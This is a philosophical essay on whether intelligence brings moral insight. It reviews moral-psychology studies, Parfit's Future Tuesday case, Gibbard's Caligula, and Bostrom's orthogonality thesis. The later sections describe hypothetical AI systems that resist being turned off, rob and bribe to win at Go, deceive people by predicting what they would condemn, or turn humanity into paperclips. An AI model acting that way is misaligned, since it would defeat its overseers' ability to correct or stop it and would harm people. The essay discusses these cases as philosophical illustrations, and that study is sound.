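The most common test of moral judgement is the Defining Issues Test, according to *To kill or not to kill*, a review of such measures. The psychologist James Rest published it in 1974, drawing on Lawrence Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. *DIT2* (Rest, Narvaez and colleagues, 1999) describes how it works. People read a dilemma, such as whether a man called Heinz should steal a drug to save his dying wife, then rate and rank a list of questions by how much they matter to the decision. Some questions concern what the characters stand to gain or lose, some concern upholding laws and norms, and others appeal to ideals that a whole society could share and debate. Rest's team calls this last kind of thinking "postconventional",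 and people who give it more weight score higher, whatever they think Heinz should do.

Scores rise with education, which accounts for 30% to 50% of the variation in mixed samples. Students gain about 0.8 of a standard deviation during college, where the standard deviation is the usual measure of how widely scores spread around the average. Scores also have a correlation of at least 0.6 with tests of moral comprehension. (A correlation of 1 means that one score perfectly predicts the other, and a correlation of 0 means that it is no help.)

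Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995) suspected that the Defining Issues Test mostly measures verbal ability. *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal-Ability* reports their two studies of adolescents in the top 0.5% for intellectual ability. These adolescents scored higher than their average-ability peers and higher than college freshmen four or five years older. Their advantage appeared to come from their verbal ability, and the researchers could not confirm that the test measured anything distinct from it, which weakens the scores as evidence for the tendency claim.

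Rest and colleagues reply that scores predict people's education, behaviour and views on public policy even after allowing for verbal ability and general intelligence. If so, the test measures something besides these abilities. But its design gives good readers an advantage, because Rest's team expects people to give a low rating to any item that makes no sense to them. Someone who cares deeply about justice but struggles with abstract prose could score low for that reason alone.

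One way to avoid the problem is to use a nonverbal test. In *Individual Differences in Moral Development* (2016), Beißert and Hasselhorn gave 129 German children aged six to eight an intelligence test made up only of figures and patterns. About half of the children came from programmes for the gifted, and IQs ranged from 82 to 145. The children also heard four picture stories about wrongs such as stealing another child's sweets, and said whether the act was okay, how they would feel if they had done it, and why. The researchers found no significant correlation between intelligence and moral development for any story. The sample gave a 90% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.3, but the study could easily have missed a weaker one. Six-year-olds may also be too young for the kind of reasoning in which intelligence helps.

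### Ability and moral attitudes

Zakharin and Bates (2025), in *Higher cognitive ability linked to weaker moral foundations in UK adults*, asked adults what they value, using a questionnaire based on moral foundations theory. The theory traces moral judgements to six intuitive concerns. Care and equality protect individuals, while proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity hold groups together. In the first study, 463 people completed the questionnaire and tests of verbal, numerical and abstract reasoning. For the second study, which had 857 participants, they registered their hypotheses in advance.

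More intelligent people endorsed all six foundations less strongly. The coefficients linking general intelligence to the group-binding foundations were −0.24 in the first study and −0.25 in the second, and those for care and equality were −0.19 and −0.18. These associations are modest, since a correlation of −0.25 accounts for only about 6% of the variation. Dolan (2025), in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds*, suggests that analytical thinking may dampen the emotional reactions behind moral intuitions. A more mundane explanation is that people who do well on reasoning tests are more reluctant to agree strongly with any general statement, whether or not it is about morality.

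Even if the associations are real, lower scores on all six scales could go with either better or worse moral judgement. Someone who cares less about authority might be less likely to accept a hierarchy of masters and slaves, but someone who cares less about equality might be more likely to accept it.

In contrast, PsyPost's *Intelligent individuals tend to value self-directedness and benevolence, study finds* reports a weak positive link between intelligence and benevolence. The link came from crystallised intelligence (acquired knowledge and vocabulary) rather than fluid intelligence (the ability to solve unfamiliar problems). This fits the results for the Defining Issues Test, where the advantage came from verbal ability, and for the German children, whose scores on wordless puzzles predicted nothing. Where clever people do better on moral tests, they may have learned more of their society's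 moral ideas rather than reasoned their way to new ones.

PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts progressive views, but only after college* (2026) describes a study of Minnesota families, including 3,291 middle-aged parents. The researchers suggest that abler students absorb more of what their professors teach. If so, whether intelligence brings moral insight depends on what the professors believe. An able student at Freiburg in 1933, when the rector, Martin Heidegger, publicly supported Hitler, would have absorbed very different views.

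Researchers have also looked at willingness to kill one person to save several, the kind of trade in von Neumann's case for a first strike. Many psychologists think deliberate reasoning leads people to accept such trades. Bostyn and colleagues (2020) combined three studies in *Bright Mind, Moral Mind?* and found that intelligence was unrelated to whether people accepted the trades. Philosophers disagree about whether such trades are right, so a correlation in either direction would not have shown that intelligent people judge better.

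### Why no test comes with an answer key

An arithmetic test can measure skill because everyone agrees on the answers. A test of moral insight would also need correct answers, and whoever writes it has to decide what they are. A slaveholder in 1850 could have written a test that abolitionists did badly on, then reported statistically sound results showing that they lacked moral insight.

Although the Defining Issues Test scores people's reasons instead of their verdicts, it still depends on a judgment that some reasons are better than others. In a companion article, Rest, Narvaez and colleagues say their definition of postconventional thinking covers nearly all modern philosophers, from socialists to libertarians. It excludes Nietzsche, who thought cooperation was a trick by the weak, and ethical theories that rest on claims to know God's will. It also excludes emotivism, the early form of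 expressivism that Ayer held. Excluding these views means taking a side in disputes that are still unresolved. Excluding emotivism is especially odd, because an emotivist can care as much about justice as anyone.

High scorers also tend to be politically liberal. Rest and colleagues report correlations of 0.4 to 0.6 between test scores and political attitudes. They argue that moral development and politics are distinct but correlated, as height and weight are. That may be right, but a conservative who thinks the test simply rewards liberal opinions has no way to check that is comparable to measuring height with a ruler.

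Even if we accept the scoring, a high score may not show moral insight. Kant would probably have scored very well, because he thought universal principles mattered more than anything else, but the test would not have shown that in the 1780s he failed to apply his own principle to Africans.

A moral test that asked only about matters on which nearly everyone agrees, such as whether slavery is wrong, would avoid controversy but could not show whether intelligence helps people discover moral truths. Almost everyone alive today would pass because of their upbringing. Scoring people by consistency would not work either, since a consistent defender of slavery would get full marks.

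### What a correlation of 0.3 would mean

Suppose someone had a perfect measure of moral insight and found that its correlation with cognitive ability was 0.3. The tendency claim would then be true, if the correlation held with other things equal. Suppose also that the two scores are jointly normal, meaning that each follows a bell curve and that insight among people of any given ability also follows a bell curve, with the same spread at every level of ability. With both scores measured in standard deviations from the average, the chance that a very able person has below-average insight is as follows.

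1. Take someone 3 standard deviations above average in ability, which is an IQ of 145. Their expected insight is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9.
2. People with this ability still differ in insight. The standard deviation among them is √(1 − 0.3²) = √0.91 ≈ 0.954.
3. Average insight in the whole population is 0, which is 0.9 ÷ 0.954 ≈ 0.943 of these smaller standard deviations below what we expect of them.
4. About 17% of a normal distribution lies more than 0.943 standard deviations below its mean, so the chance of below-average insight is about 17%.

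The table gives the same calculation for other abilities and correlations. For someone of average ability, the chance is always 50%.

| Ability above average | Correlation 0.1 | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 standard deviation | 46% | 38% | 28% |
| 2 standard deviations | 42% | 26% | 12% |
| 3 standard deviations | 38% | 17% | 4% |

In a country of 100 million people, about 135,000 would have an IQ of 145 or more. If the correlation between IQ and moral insight were 0.3, some 20,000 of them would have below-average moral insight. A historian could therefore find many examples of highly intelligent people with poor moral insight, even though people with higher IQs would tend to have better moral insight.

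The 17% figure also understates how often very able people would be wrong about particular questions. Someone with well above average insight may still accept slavery where almost everyone else does. Aristotle could have been wiser than most Athenians about justice and still have been wrong about slavery.

### Whether clever people are less biased

Intelligence could help less than expected if people use it mainly to defend what they already believe. *Myside bias* is the tendency to judge evidence and arguments in ways that favour one's own opinions. Keith Stanovich, Richard West and Maggie Toplak reviewed experiments on it in *Myside Bias, Rational Thinking, and Intelligence* (2013) and concluded that the size of the bias has very little to do with intelligence.

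In one of these experiments, American students read about a car that was eight times as likely as a typical family car to kill the people in another car in a crash. Some were told that it was a German car and asked whether the United States should ban it, and about 78% said yes. Others were told that it was a Ford Explorer and asked whether Germany should ban it, and only about 51% said yes. Both groups were judging the same risk, so something went wrong whether or not such a car ought to be banned. Students with high scores on ability tests showed about as much of this bias as the rest. The students were all at university, however, so the experiment could not compare them with people of much lower ability.

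In *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government* (2017), Dan Kahan, Ellen Peters and colleagues gave 1,111 American adults a short test of numeracy, the ability to reason with numbers, and then showed them invented results from an experiment. Some people saw results for a new skin cream.

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 |

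The rash got worse for 25% of those who used the cream (75 of 298) and 16% of those who did not (21 of 128), so the cream seems to do harm. Many people instead notice that 223 is the biggest number and conclude that the cream works. As one would expect, more numerate people were better at interpreting the results correctly.

Others saw the same numbers presented as crime results for cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns. In some versions the correct answer was that the ban reduced crime, and in others that it increased crime. Numerate people now did much better than less numerate people mainly when the correct answer suited their politics. Among highly numerate people, those whose politics fitted the correct answer were 45 percentage points more likely to get it right than those whose politics conflicted with it. Among less numerate people, the gap was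 25 points. Kahan and his colleagues concluded that numerate people use their skill selectively, working through the figures when the obvious answer is unwelcome and accepting that answer when it suits them.

If this were generally true, more able people would hold more polarised beliefs about the facts on which moral conclusions depend. But later studies have not supported the claim that numeracy makes the bias worse. In *Motivated Numeracy and Active Reasoning in a Western European Sample*, Paul Connor, Emily Sullivan and colleagues gave 746 people similar problems about immigration. The participants were biased towards their own side, but the more numerate were no more polarised than the others. Michael Stagnaro, Ben Tappin and David Rand also found no link between numeracy and this bias in a large random sample of Americans, as reported in *No Association between Numerical Ability and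 Politically Motivated Reasoning in a Large US Probability Sample* (2023).

The replications support Stanovich and his colleagues' conclusion that ability neither cures this kind of bias nor clearly makes it worse. This is mildly reassuring for the tendency claim, given Bernard Williams's suggestion that Aristotle went wrong because he tried to justify slavery, which most Greeks did not attempt. But participants spend only a few minutes on a table of figures, so these experiments do not test what clever people can talk themselves into when, like Aristotle, they have years to construct a theory.

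### How ethics professors behave

High scorers behave better than average in some ways. According to PsyPost's *Intelligence predicts prosocial behaviors like voting and charitable giving*, researchers compared military recruits' test scores with their later behaviour. Among men, each additional standard deviation of ability went with a 40% higher likelihood of giving to charity and a 31% higher likelihood of voting. The figures for women were similar. Because the study measured conduct, it offers little evidence about whether the recruits who gave money had better moral judgement than those who did not.

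Ethics professors can be compared with other professors, who are presumably about as intelligent, so any difference between the groups should reflect the ethicists' training or their interest in the subject. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethics Professors*, surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other departments. They asked about eight matters, including voting, giving to charity, eating meat, donating blood and organs, and keeping in touch with one's mother. The professors said both what they thought was right and what they did.

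Ethicists had somewhat stricter opinions but did not behave better. Sixty percent of them said that regularly eating mammals was morally bad, compared with 45% of other philosophers and 19% of other professors. Yet 37% of the ethicists had eaten mammal meat at their last evening meal, compared with 33% of the other philosophers and 45% of the other professors, and these differences were small enough to be due to chance. Ethicists were also no more consistent overall. Schwitzgebel reports that, compared with the other groups, their behaviour matched their opinions more closely on voting and less closely on charity.

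People may lie about their own behaviour or misremember it in their own favour, so the researchers also checked some of the answers by sending the professors emails that appeared to come from students. BioEdge gives the reply rates as 62% for ethicists and 58% for non-philosophers, which is not a significant difference. Professors who claimed to answer at least 98% of students' emails answered only 64% of the test emails. *The Behavior of Ethicists* points out that direct observation is also limited, because researchers can watch many ethicists at once only in places such as conferences, where they may not behave as they normally do.

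Philipp Schönegger and Johannes Wagner repeated the survey with 417 professors in German-speaking countries, as Open Culture's *Do Ethicists Behave Better Than the Rest of Us* (2019) reports. They again found that ethicists behaved no better on most issues. This time, ethicists' opinions were not consistently stricter, and on some issues they were more lenient. Meat was the exception, as ethicists disapproved of it more and said they ate less of it.

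Rust and Schwitzgebel (2013), in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Power of Reason*, think their results challenge the idea that explicit reasoning does much to improve people's opinions and conduct. Schwitzgebel offers one explanation in *Jerks, Zombie Robots, and Other Philosophical Misadventures*, where he says of philosophers that "with enough work, we can concoct a moral rationalization for anything!" But the American answers about meat suggest a different failure. Ethicists who wanted to rationalise eating meat could have decided that it was fine. Many said it was wrong, and some of them presumably ate it anyway. If they are right about meat, those who ate it saw what was right but didn't act on it.

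### Whether philosophers' judgements are more stable

Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman tested philosophers' moral judgement in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012). They gave moral puzzles to more than 300 professional philosophers, as well as to other academics and members of the public. In one well-known pair of puzzles, a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. A bystander can save them in one version by diverting the trolley onto a side track, where it will kill one person, and in the other by pushing a man into its path. The researchers varied the order in which people saw the puzzles.

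The order changed philosophers' answers about as much as everyone else's. It also affected whether philosophers later endorsed general principles such as the doctrine of double effect, which says that it can be permissible to cause a harm as a side effect even when it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In a second study, *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked some participants to stop and think about different versions of a case before answering, but this made no difference to the effect of order. Philosophers who said that they were experts on these issues, or that they already had a stable opinion about them, were just as susceptible.

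Researchers can find errors with these experiments without knowing which moral answers are correct. If a philosopher would accept a principle after seeing trolley cases in one order and reject it after seeing them in the other, at least one of those answers is mistaken. The experiments can expose unreliable judgement in this way, but they could not show that someone with perfectly stable opinions has moral insight.

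It may be reasonable to let one case influence how we judge the next, and that could explain why the philosophers' answers to individual cases varied with the order. It explains the effect on principles less easily, because the philosophers had all seen the same cases by the time they were asked about principles, so the order gave nobody extra evidence. A better defence of the philosophers is that the puzzles are hard by design. Someone who wavers about whether to divert a trolley may be entirely steady about slavery, and the experiments did not test judgements of that kind.

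## Imagined minds that reason without mistakes: Caligula and the paperclip maximiser

Every real person discussed so far had some false belief, bias or inconsistency that might explain part of his moral error. To rule out such explanations, philosophers have imagined *ideally coherent* agents, who have no false non-moral beliefs and whose values are consistent. If such an agent could still think that terrible things were worth doing, then facts and logic would not be enough for moral insight. The amended guarantee claim, that intelligence plus the facts ensures moral insight, could then be true only if intelligence included more than logic.

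### Caligula without the madness

The Roman emperor Caligula had a reputation for cruelty and possibly insanity. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly clear-headed version of him whose aim is to make other people suffer. This Caligula knows exactly how much his victims suffer. He does not believe that they deserve it, that they belong to an inferior race or that Rome will benefit. His values are also consistent, because he has no principle of human dignity that his cruelty would violate.

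Gibbard was responding to Christine Korsgaard, a modern follower of Kant, who argues that anyone who values anything must value humanity, both their own and other people's. Caligula is meant to show that a person can be consistent without valuing the humanity of others. To be consistent, he might have to admit that his victims have as much reason to escape as he has to catch them, but he can admit this and still torture them.

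Evidence about Carthage might have changed Aristotle's mind about foreigners, and a reminder of the formula of humanity might have changed Kant's mind about slavery. Caligula already has all the evidence, and he never accepted the formula. Unless Korsgaard is right, nobody could argue him out of his cruelty using only ordinary facts and logic.

The definition of an ideally coherent agent rules out only false *non-moral* beliefs, so it leaves open whether Caligula is making a moral error. A realist can say that he is, because suffering is bad whether or not he minds it and he has failed to see this. An anti-realist can accept the same description of him but deny that there is any such fact for him to miss.

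### The man who ignores future Tuesdays

Derek Parfit thought that a person could be irrational without having any false beliefs, and his best-known example is a man who harms only himself. *Reasons and Persons* (Parfit, 1984) describes a hedonist who cares equally about all his future pains and pleasures, except that he never cares about those on a future Tuesday. When Tuesday comes, he minds pain as much as anyone, but beforehand he would choose an agonising operation on Tuesday over a much milder one on Wednesday. He knows that the Tuesday operation will hurt more, that he will be the one in pain, and that Tuesday is just a name on a calendar.

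Parfit argues against David Hume's view that a desire can be unreasonable only if it involves a mistake in belief or theoretical reasoning. He uses "irrational" to mean "open to rational criticism", which is a matter of degree.

1. The man prefers the worse of two pains.
2. The only thing he can say for it is that it will happen on a Tuesday.
3. That is no reason to prefer it.
4. To prefer the worse of two pains for no reason is irrational.
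5. So his preference is irrational, although it rests on no false belief.

Few desires are irrational by this argument. Parfit does not think it irrational to love cold showers or hate the squeak of chalk, because people can't be wrong about which sensations they like. Someone who chooses the worse pain as a penance, or to toughen himself, has a reason. Parfit objects only to arbitrary distinctions between equally bad pains. In another of his examples, a man cares half as much about anything more than a year away. He would choose three weeks of pain in 13 months over two weeks in 11 months, because at half weight the three weeks count as only a week and a half.

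A follower of Hume might reply that nobody who thought clearly would have such desires. Parfit answers that if the claim is true by definition, the follower has conceded that some desires are irrational in themselves. If it is a prediction, it may be correct, but a complete theory of rationality should still explain what would be wrong with such a desire if somebody had it.

Parfit later used a similar thought against subjectivism about reasons, the view that what we have reason to do depends on what we want. Sobel (2011), in *Parfit's Case against Subjectivism*, calls this the Agony Argument. Its premises are that we have a reason now to avoid future agony and that subjectivists cannot account for this reason. Sobel accepts the first premise. A subjectivist could dispute the second by saying that my future desire for the agony to stop gives me a reason now to avoid it. That would explain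 why the man has reason to avoid agony on Tuesday, when he will want it to stop, but it would not give Caligula a reason to spare his victims, because they are the ones who want the torture to stop.

### Imagining the Tuesday man in full

Sharon Street, a constructivist best known for an evolutionary argument against moral realism, answered Parfit in the 2009 paper *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference*. She thinks that once we imagine the man in enough detail, he is very strange but makes no mistake. Richard Chappell criticises her conclusion in the blog post *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), which also describes two ways she fills in the story.

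In the version closest to Parfit's wording, the man's preferences change at midnight, so on Tuesday itself he cares about his pain normally. Street points out that his earlier and later selves are effectively in conflict. Suppose his operation is booked for Wednesday. On Monday he would pay £10 to move it to Tuesday, and on Tuesday morning he would pay another £10 to move it back. He would end up with his original booking and be £20 poorer. Even a follower of Hume can criticise that, because it is bad planning by the man's own standards. He could prevent it by making the Tuesday booking impossible to change. But Chappell says it is almost as if a different person took over the man's body every Tuesday, so the earlier self might be doing something *morally* wrong by arranging for that person to suffer.

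In the other version, the man, whom Street calls Indy, is indifferent to pain on Tuesdays. Some odd evolutionary history has given him a weekly cycle, and on Tuesdays he feels pain with the detachment of a Buddhist monk walking on hot coals and does not really suffer from it. For him, booking the operation for Tuesday is as sensible as asking for an anaesthetic.

Chappell objects that Indy does not care about Tuesdays as such. Locked in a dungeon without a calendar, he could tell it was Tuesday because he had stopped minding pain. His preference therefore follows a real difference in how pain affects him, whereas Parfit's question concerns pains that differ only in their date. To remove that difference, Chappell imagines a machine that can produce any experience. Indy must choose between moderate suffering on Wednesday and intense suffering on Tuesday, when he will be brainwashed if necessary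 into thinking it is Wednesday. If he chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays, and if he chooses Tuesday, Chappell thinks he no longer looks reasonable.

Chappell's post shows that Indy is a poor substitute for the man Parfit needs, but it does not show that a man who chose the intense suffering would be making a mistake. For that claim, Chappell relies on the intuition that the choice is irrational. Street can question how far we should trust our intuitions about someone so unlike us. We find it hard to imagine not dreading tomorrow's agony, so we may be attributing our own dread to him. Chappell can answer that the man's feelings are irrelevant, since a date is no reason to choose agony. They then disagree about whether anyone can have a reason that does not depend on what he cares about, and further details about the man will not settle that.

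### Whether Parfit's argument applies to Caligula

Even if Parfit is right about Tuesdays, his criticism may not apply to Caligula. Parfit's nearest example involving other people is a man who cares greatly about everyone within a mile of his home and very little about anyone further away. After a fire, he will give generously to victims just inside the limit and nothing to those a quarter of a mile beyond it. Parfit calls this irrational because the line is arbitrary. But he says having no concern for others at all, "though deplorable, may not be irrational". Caligula would torture anyone, so he draws no such line.

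Parfit's objection to arbitrary lines therefore works best against people who care about some human beings and not others. An Athenian might have known that foreigners could deliberate as well as Greeks and still thought that only Greeks had a right to be free. If he had no further reason for treating them differently, he would resemble the man who cares only about people within a mile of his home. He could become consistent by opposing slavery, but also by deciding that nobody had a right to be free.

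Parfit also says it is irrational to want something that is in no respect worth wanting, and even more irrational to want something worth avoiding. By this principle, Caligula would be irrational if other people's agony is worth avoiding *from his point of view*. It is easy to accept that the Tuesday man's own agony is worth avoiding from his point of view, because he will hate the pain when it comes, but Caligula never hates the pain he causes. Parfit describes the view that reason requires everyone to care about morality and other people's needs, but he calls it controversial and leaves open whether it is true.

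Street has a different answer. According to Angra Mainyu's comment on exapologist's blog post about Street's work, *In Which My Metaethical Intuitions Have Finally Found a Home*, she separates moral reasons from reasons overall. Caligula's cruelty might then count as morally wrong in the ordinary sense, even though he has no overall reason to stop. Angra Mainyu finds this intriguing but possibly awkward. If torture is wrong whatever anyone values, some moral truths do not depend on our attitudes, and a constructivist like Street would have to say that these truths do not by themselves give anyone a reason to act.

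On that view, Caligula could know that torture is wrong and still torture people, which would make him an amoralist rather than an example of moral error.

### The paperclip maximiser

Philosophers now discuss a similar problem using an imagined machine. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) describes an artificial intelligence whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. In the usual version of the story, it is far more intelligent than any human and turns everything into paperclips, including us. Bostrom also suggests machines whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on a particular island or to calculate the digits of pi.

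These machines illustrate his orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis shows intelligence and the other shows goals, nearly every point represents a possible mind. Bostrom says "almost" because there are a few exceptions. For example, a very simple mind may have no room for a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

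Bostrom defines intelligence as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He says Parfit's imagined man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays could be intelligent in this sense, whether or not he is irrational, because he could be brilliant at arranging his affairs so that all his agony falls on Tuesdays. Bostrom argues similarly that even if there are moral facts that would motivate anyone who fully understood them, an agent might be a superb planner and lack whatever faculty is needed to understand them.

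The narrow definition makes the orthogonality thesis hard to refute, but someone could accept the thesis and still believe that a mind with great intelligence in the usual, broader sense would discover what is right. The thesis is also about which minds are possible, not how often great intelligence and bad goals would occur together.

Bostrom gets some support from Hume, who thought that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without a desire. If so, no moral belief could by itself stop the machine from making paperclips. But Bostrom says his thesis does not require Hume to be right. If some beliefs can motivate on their own, a strong enough desire for paperclips might outweigh them, or a highly intelligent machine might never come to hold them.

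### Whether intelligence includes questioning one's goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, argue that people who fear a superintelligence use the word "intelligence" in two senses. These people imagine a mind that outdoes human beings at nearly everything when they explain why it would be so powerful, but one that is good only at reaching its goals when they explain why those goals might be terrible. Müller and Cannon accept the orthogonality thesis for this second, "instrumental" kind of intelligence. But a person brought up to count grains of sand could ask whether it was worth doing and then stop, and Müller and Cannon see no reason why a mind with greater *general* intelligence could not do the same.

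Müller and Cannon's main illustration is an imaginary Go-playing program whose only goal is to win. To become dangerous, it has to think beyond the board and realise that it cannot win if someone turns it off, or that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent. They ask why a program that can work this out could not also conclude that stabbing people hurts them and should therefore be avoided, or that some things matter more than Go.

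In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that being able to consider a thought is different from concluding that it is true. A superintelligence could consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and its intelligence would lead it to answer no. It could also consider whether killing everyone would be bad, and might again answer no if "bad" meant "likely to reduce the number of games I win".

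He gives a similar account of goals. If something prompts the paperclip maximiser to consider protecting ecosystems instead, the only standard it has for comparing the two goals is the number of paperclips each would lead to, so it should nearly always keep its present goal. Häggström describes an exception, in which a more powerful machine threatens to destroy the paperclip maximiser and every paperclip it finds, but offers to build and maintain a mountain of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if the maximiser agrees to care about ecosystems instead. The paperclip maximiser would then rewrite its own goal, because doing so would produce more paperclips.

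Häggström admits that his argument is slightly circular, because it assumes that a very intelligent mind could have a fixed goal of this sort, which is part of what his opponents doubt. His argument would fail if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent could learn them, and learning them compelled the agent to act on them. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and doubts it, but does not claim to have refuted it.

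People do not seem to work like the paperclip maximiser, since they sometimes give up goals they once lived for. Häggström attributes this to confusion about what their final goals are. Müller and Cannon can say instead that people sometimes see that an old goal was not worth having. We cannot tell which explanation is right just from the fact that people change their goals.

### How likely a brilliant mind with bad goals would be

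Peter Railton's version of the tendency claim is that moral learning may have the same basis as other learning. In a passage Dung quotes, Railton says that a generally intelligent machine's moral responsiveness might be "not easily removed without serious impairment" of its other abilities. This is plausible for part of moral learning. A child probably learns that hitting hurts people much as she learns that fire burns. But knowing that hitting hurts is different from minding that it does. Caligula needs that knowledge as much as a kind man does, since he could not torture people effectively without it.

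Aaronson accepts that a superintelligence might care only about paperclips, just as a person with an IQ of 180 might care mainly about heroin. But he calls this "a nontrivial achievement", because intelligence and goals usually don't become so disconnected unless something forces them to. He believes in what he calls the "Pretty Large Angle Thesis", on which intelligence and goals are largely, but not completely, independent.

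The joke has an exact meaning in statistics, where two measures can be drawn as arrows and their correlation is the cosine of the angle between them. A right angle means a correlation of 0. The correlation of 0.3 used earlier corresponds to an angle of about 73 degrees, and a correlation of 0.5 to 60 degrees. Even at 60 degrees, many very intelligent people would have poor goals. Aaronson's view therefore applies the tendency claim to goals, and it is compatible with Bostrom's thesis, which is about what is possible.

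Aaronson also supports this view by pointing to education, which he thinks has improved people's goals as well as their skills and helped to end slavery. He says that anyone who denies a practical link between intelligence and goals cannot regard education as a means of moral improvement. But education can improve how people behave without changing what they ultimately want. A boy who stops stealing when he learns how it harmed the shopkeeper may never have wanted to hurt anyone. The paperclip maximiser could learn the same fact and have no reason to stop, because it cares only about making paperclips.

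Matthew Adelstein, who blogs as Bentham's Bulldog, argues more boldly that a superintelligence should be able to discover moral truths. It would have to know a great deal of mathematics, and nobody discovers mathematical truths by observing physical objects. Adelstein thinks moral truths are similar in this respect, so a mind that can find one kind should be able to find the other. He gives little weight to the fact that we can imagine a brilliant paperclip maximiser. We can also imagine someone who rejects evolution but reasons perfectly about everything else, yet we would still expect a good general reasoner to accept evolution. Adelstein grants that his argument depends on moral realism, and he does not treat its conclusion as certain.

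Mathematics, however, is a less helpful comparison than it looks, because mathematicians prove theorems from axioms, and different sets of axioms can be equally consistent. The angles of a triangle add up to 180 degrees in Euclid's geometry and to less than 180 in hyperbolic geometry, and a perfect reasoner could master both without choosing between them. Caligula reasons perfectly from his own values, so Adelstein needs him to see that the values themselves are wrong. The comparison with evolution has a similar weakness, because someone who rejects evolution has to explain away the fossils, while Caligula has no such evidence to explain away.

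A realist can reply that some moral truths need no proof, and that the badness of agony is obvious to anyone who understands what agony is. If so, Caligula lacks an ability most people have. But the realist still has to show that this ability is part of general intelligence, and that a mind could not excel at mathematics, science and planning without it.

### Understanding morality without caring about it

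Dung replied to Müller, Cannon and Railton in 2024 by distinguishing what a mind understands from what it wants. Their arguments connect intelligence with moral *reasoning*, but the orthogonality thesis is about intelligence and final *goals*. A superintelligence might be better than anyone at saying what it ought to do, and write the best papers in ethics, while still wanting only paperclips. It could also reconsider its goal but have no motive to change it. In a short summary of his article, Dung compares such a machine to a footballer who wants only his own team to win. From the footballer's point of view, changing that goal would be a bad idea, because he might end up playing for the other side.

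Dung considers the objection that people often revise their final goals. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives that people do not revise, such as the drive to breathe. He also suggests that intelligence and goals may be independent in machines but not in humans. If that is right, the paperclip maximiser could be possible without showing much about Aristotle or Kant.

This defence also concedes a great deal to those who think that intelligence brings moral insight. Dung accepts the tendency claim, saying that, other things being equal, we should expect a more intelligent person to be better at moral reasoning and to know more about morality. He also allows that a superintelligence might know which goals are morally right, so even the guarantee claim could be true. That claim is compatible with the orthogonality thesis, because a mind could know everything about right and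 wrong without caring about doing what is right.

The paperclip maximiser is therefore a different kind of failure from most of the historical cases. Aristotle wanted to know whether slavery was just and got the answer wrong, whereas a machine that knew what was right and ignored it would have made no moral error, even if it killed many people.

Dung's concession is about moral knowledge, which is different from knowing what people *think* is right. To deceive people, a machine would need to predict which actions they would condemn, and it could do this without knowing whether they were correct. If it had learned to predict the opinions of Aristotle's fellow citizens, it would have expected them to accept slavery, but it would not have learned from this whether slavery was just.

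### What motivational internalism changes

Motivational internalism seems to offer a way to reconnect knowledge and goals. Dung discusses Häggström's 2018 argument to this effect.

1. There are objective moral truths.
2. These truths can be known, so a superintelligence would know them.
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that she morally ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it.
4. So a superintelligence would be motivated to act morally.

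Many specialists accept at least one of the disputed premises. Dung reports that 41% of metaethicists in the 2020 PhilPapers survey accepted or leaned towards internalism and 45% towards externalism. About 65% favoured moral realism. If their views on the two questions were unrelated, about 27% would be both realists and internalists (0.65 × 0.41). Dung thinks realists are more likely than others to be externalists, which would make the true figure lower.

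Many internalists also hold only *conditional internalism*, the weaker view that a moral judgement necessarily motivates people who are, for instance, psychologically normal or practically rational. A paperclip maximiser might be neither. Other internalists say that the motivation can be outweighed, so the machine might be slightly reluctant to kill people but still do it. To give the argument its best chance, Dung assumes *strong internalism*, on which a sincere moral judgement always motivates whoever makes it.

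Even then, Dung replies, internalism is a claim about what counts as a moral judgement, not a prediction of how an intelligent mind will behave. Strong internalists accept that his imaginary ethics professor, who knows moral theory but does not care, could exist. They deny only that the professor sincerely judges anything to be wrong. On one account, he uses "wrong" as if in inverted commas, to mean what other people call wrong. If a superintelligence announced that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, strong internalists would conclude that it had not made a genuine moral judgement, which Dung remarks is "not comforting".

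One could revive Häggström's argument by insisting that a mind superior to ours in every way must make genuine moral judgements, since we make them. But strong internalists think such judgements require motivation as well as understanding. A machine might surpass us in every kind of reasoning and still lack that motivation, unless having good motives is part of being intelligent.

If an unmoved paperclip maximiser is possible, what it implies for the guarantee claim depends on which view of moral judgement is right.

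| View | Could the unmoved machine sincerely judge that killing is wrong? | What follows for the guarantee claim |
|---|---|---|
| Externalism | Yes | It could be true, because the machine might have complete moral insight |
| Conditional internalism | Yes, if it is not, say, practically rational | It could be true, for the same reason |
| Strong internalism | No | It is false, because the machine is highly intelligent but makes no genuine moral judgements |

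So if strong internalism is true, the paperclip maximiser is an odd counterexample to the guarantee claim. The machine would have no moral insight of its own, but if its theoretical grasp of morality were good enough, it would answer moral questions correctly.

### What people expect of an intelligent mind

Most people do not seem to separate understanding from caring as sharply as Dung does. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett report nine studies that asked 3,895 participants how moral they expected minds of differing intelligence to be. In several studies, some participants read about a machine called OmegaAI and others about a man called Tom. People generally expected the more intelligent version of either to be more moral.

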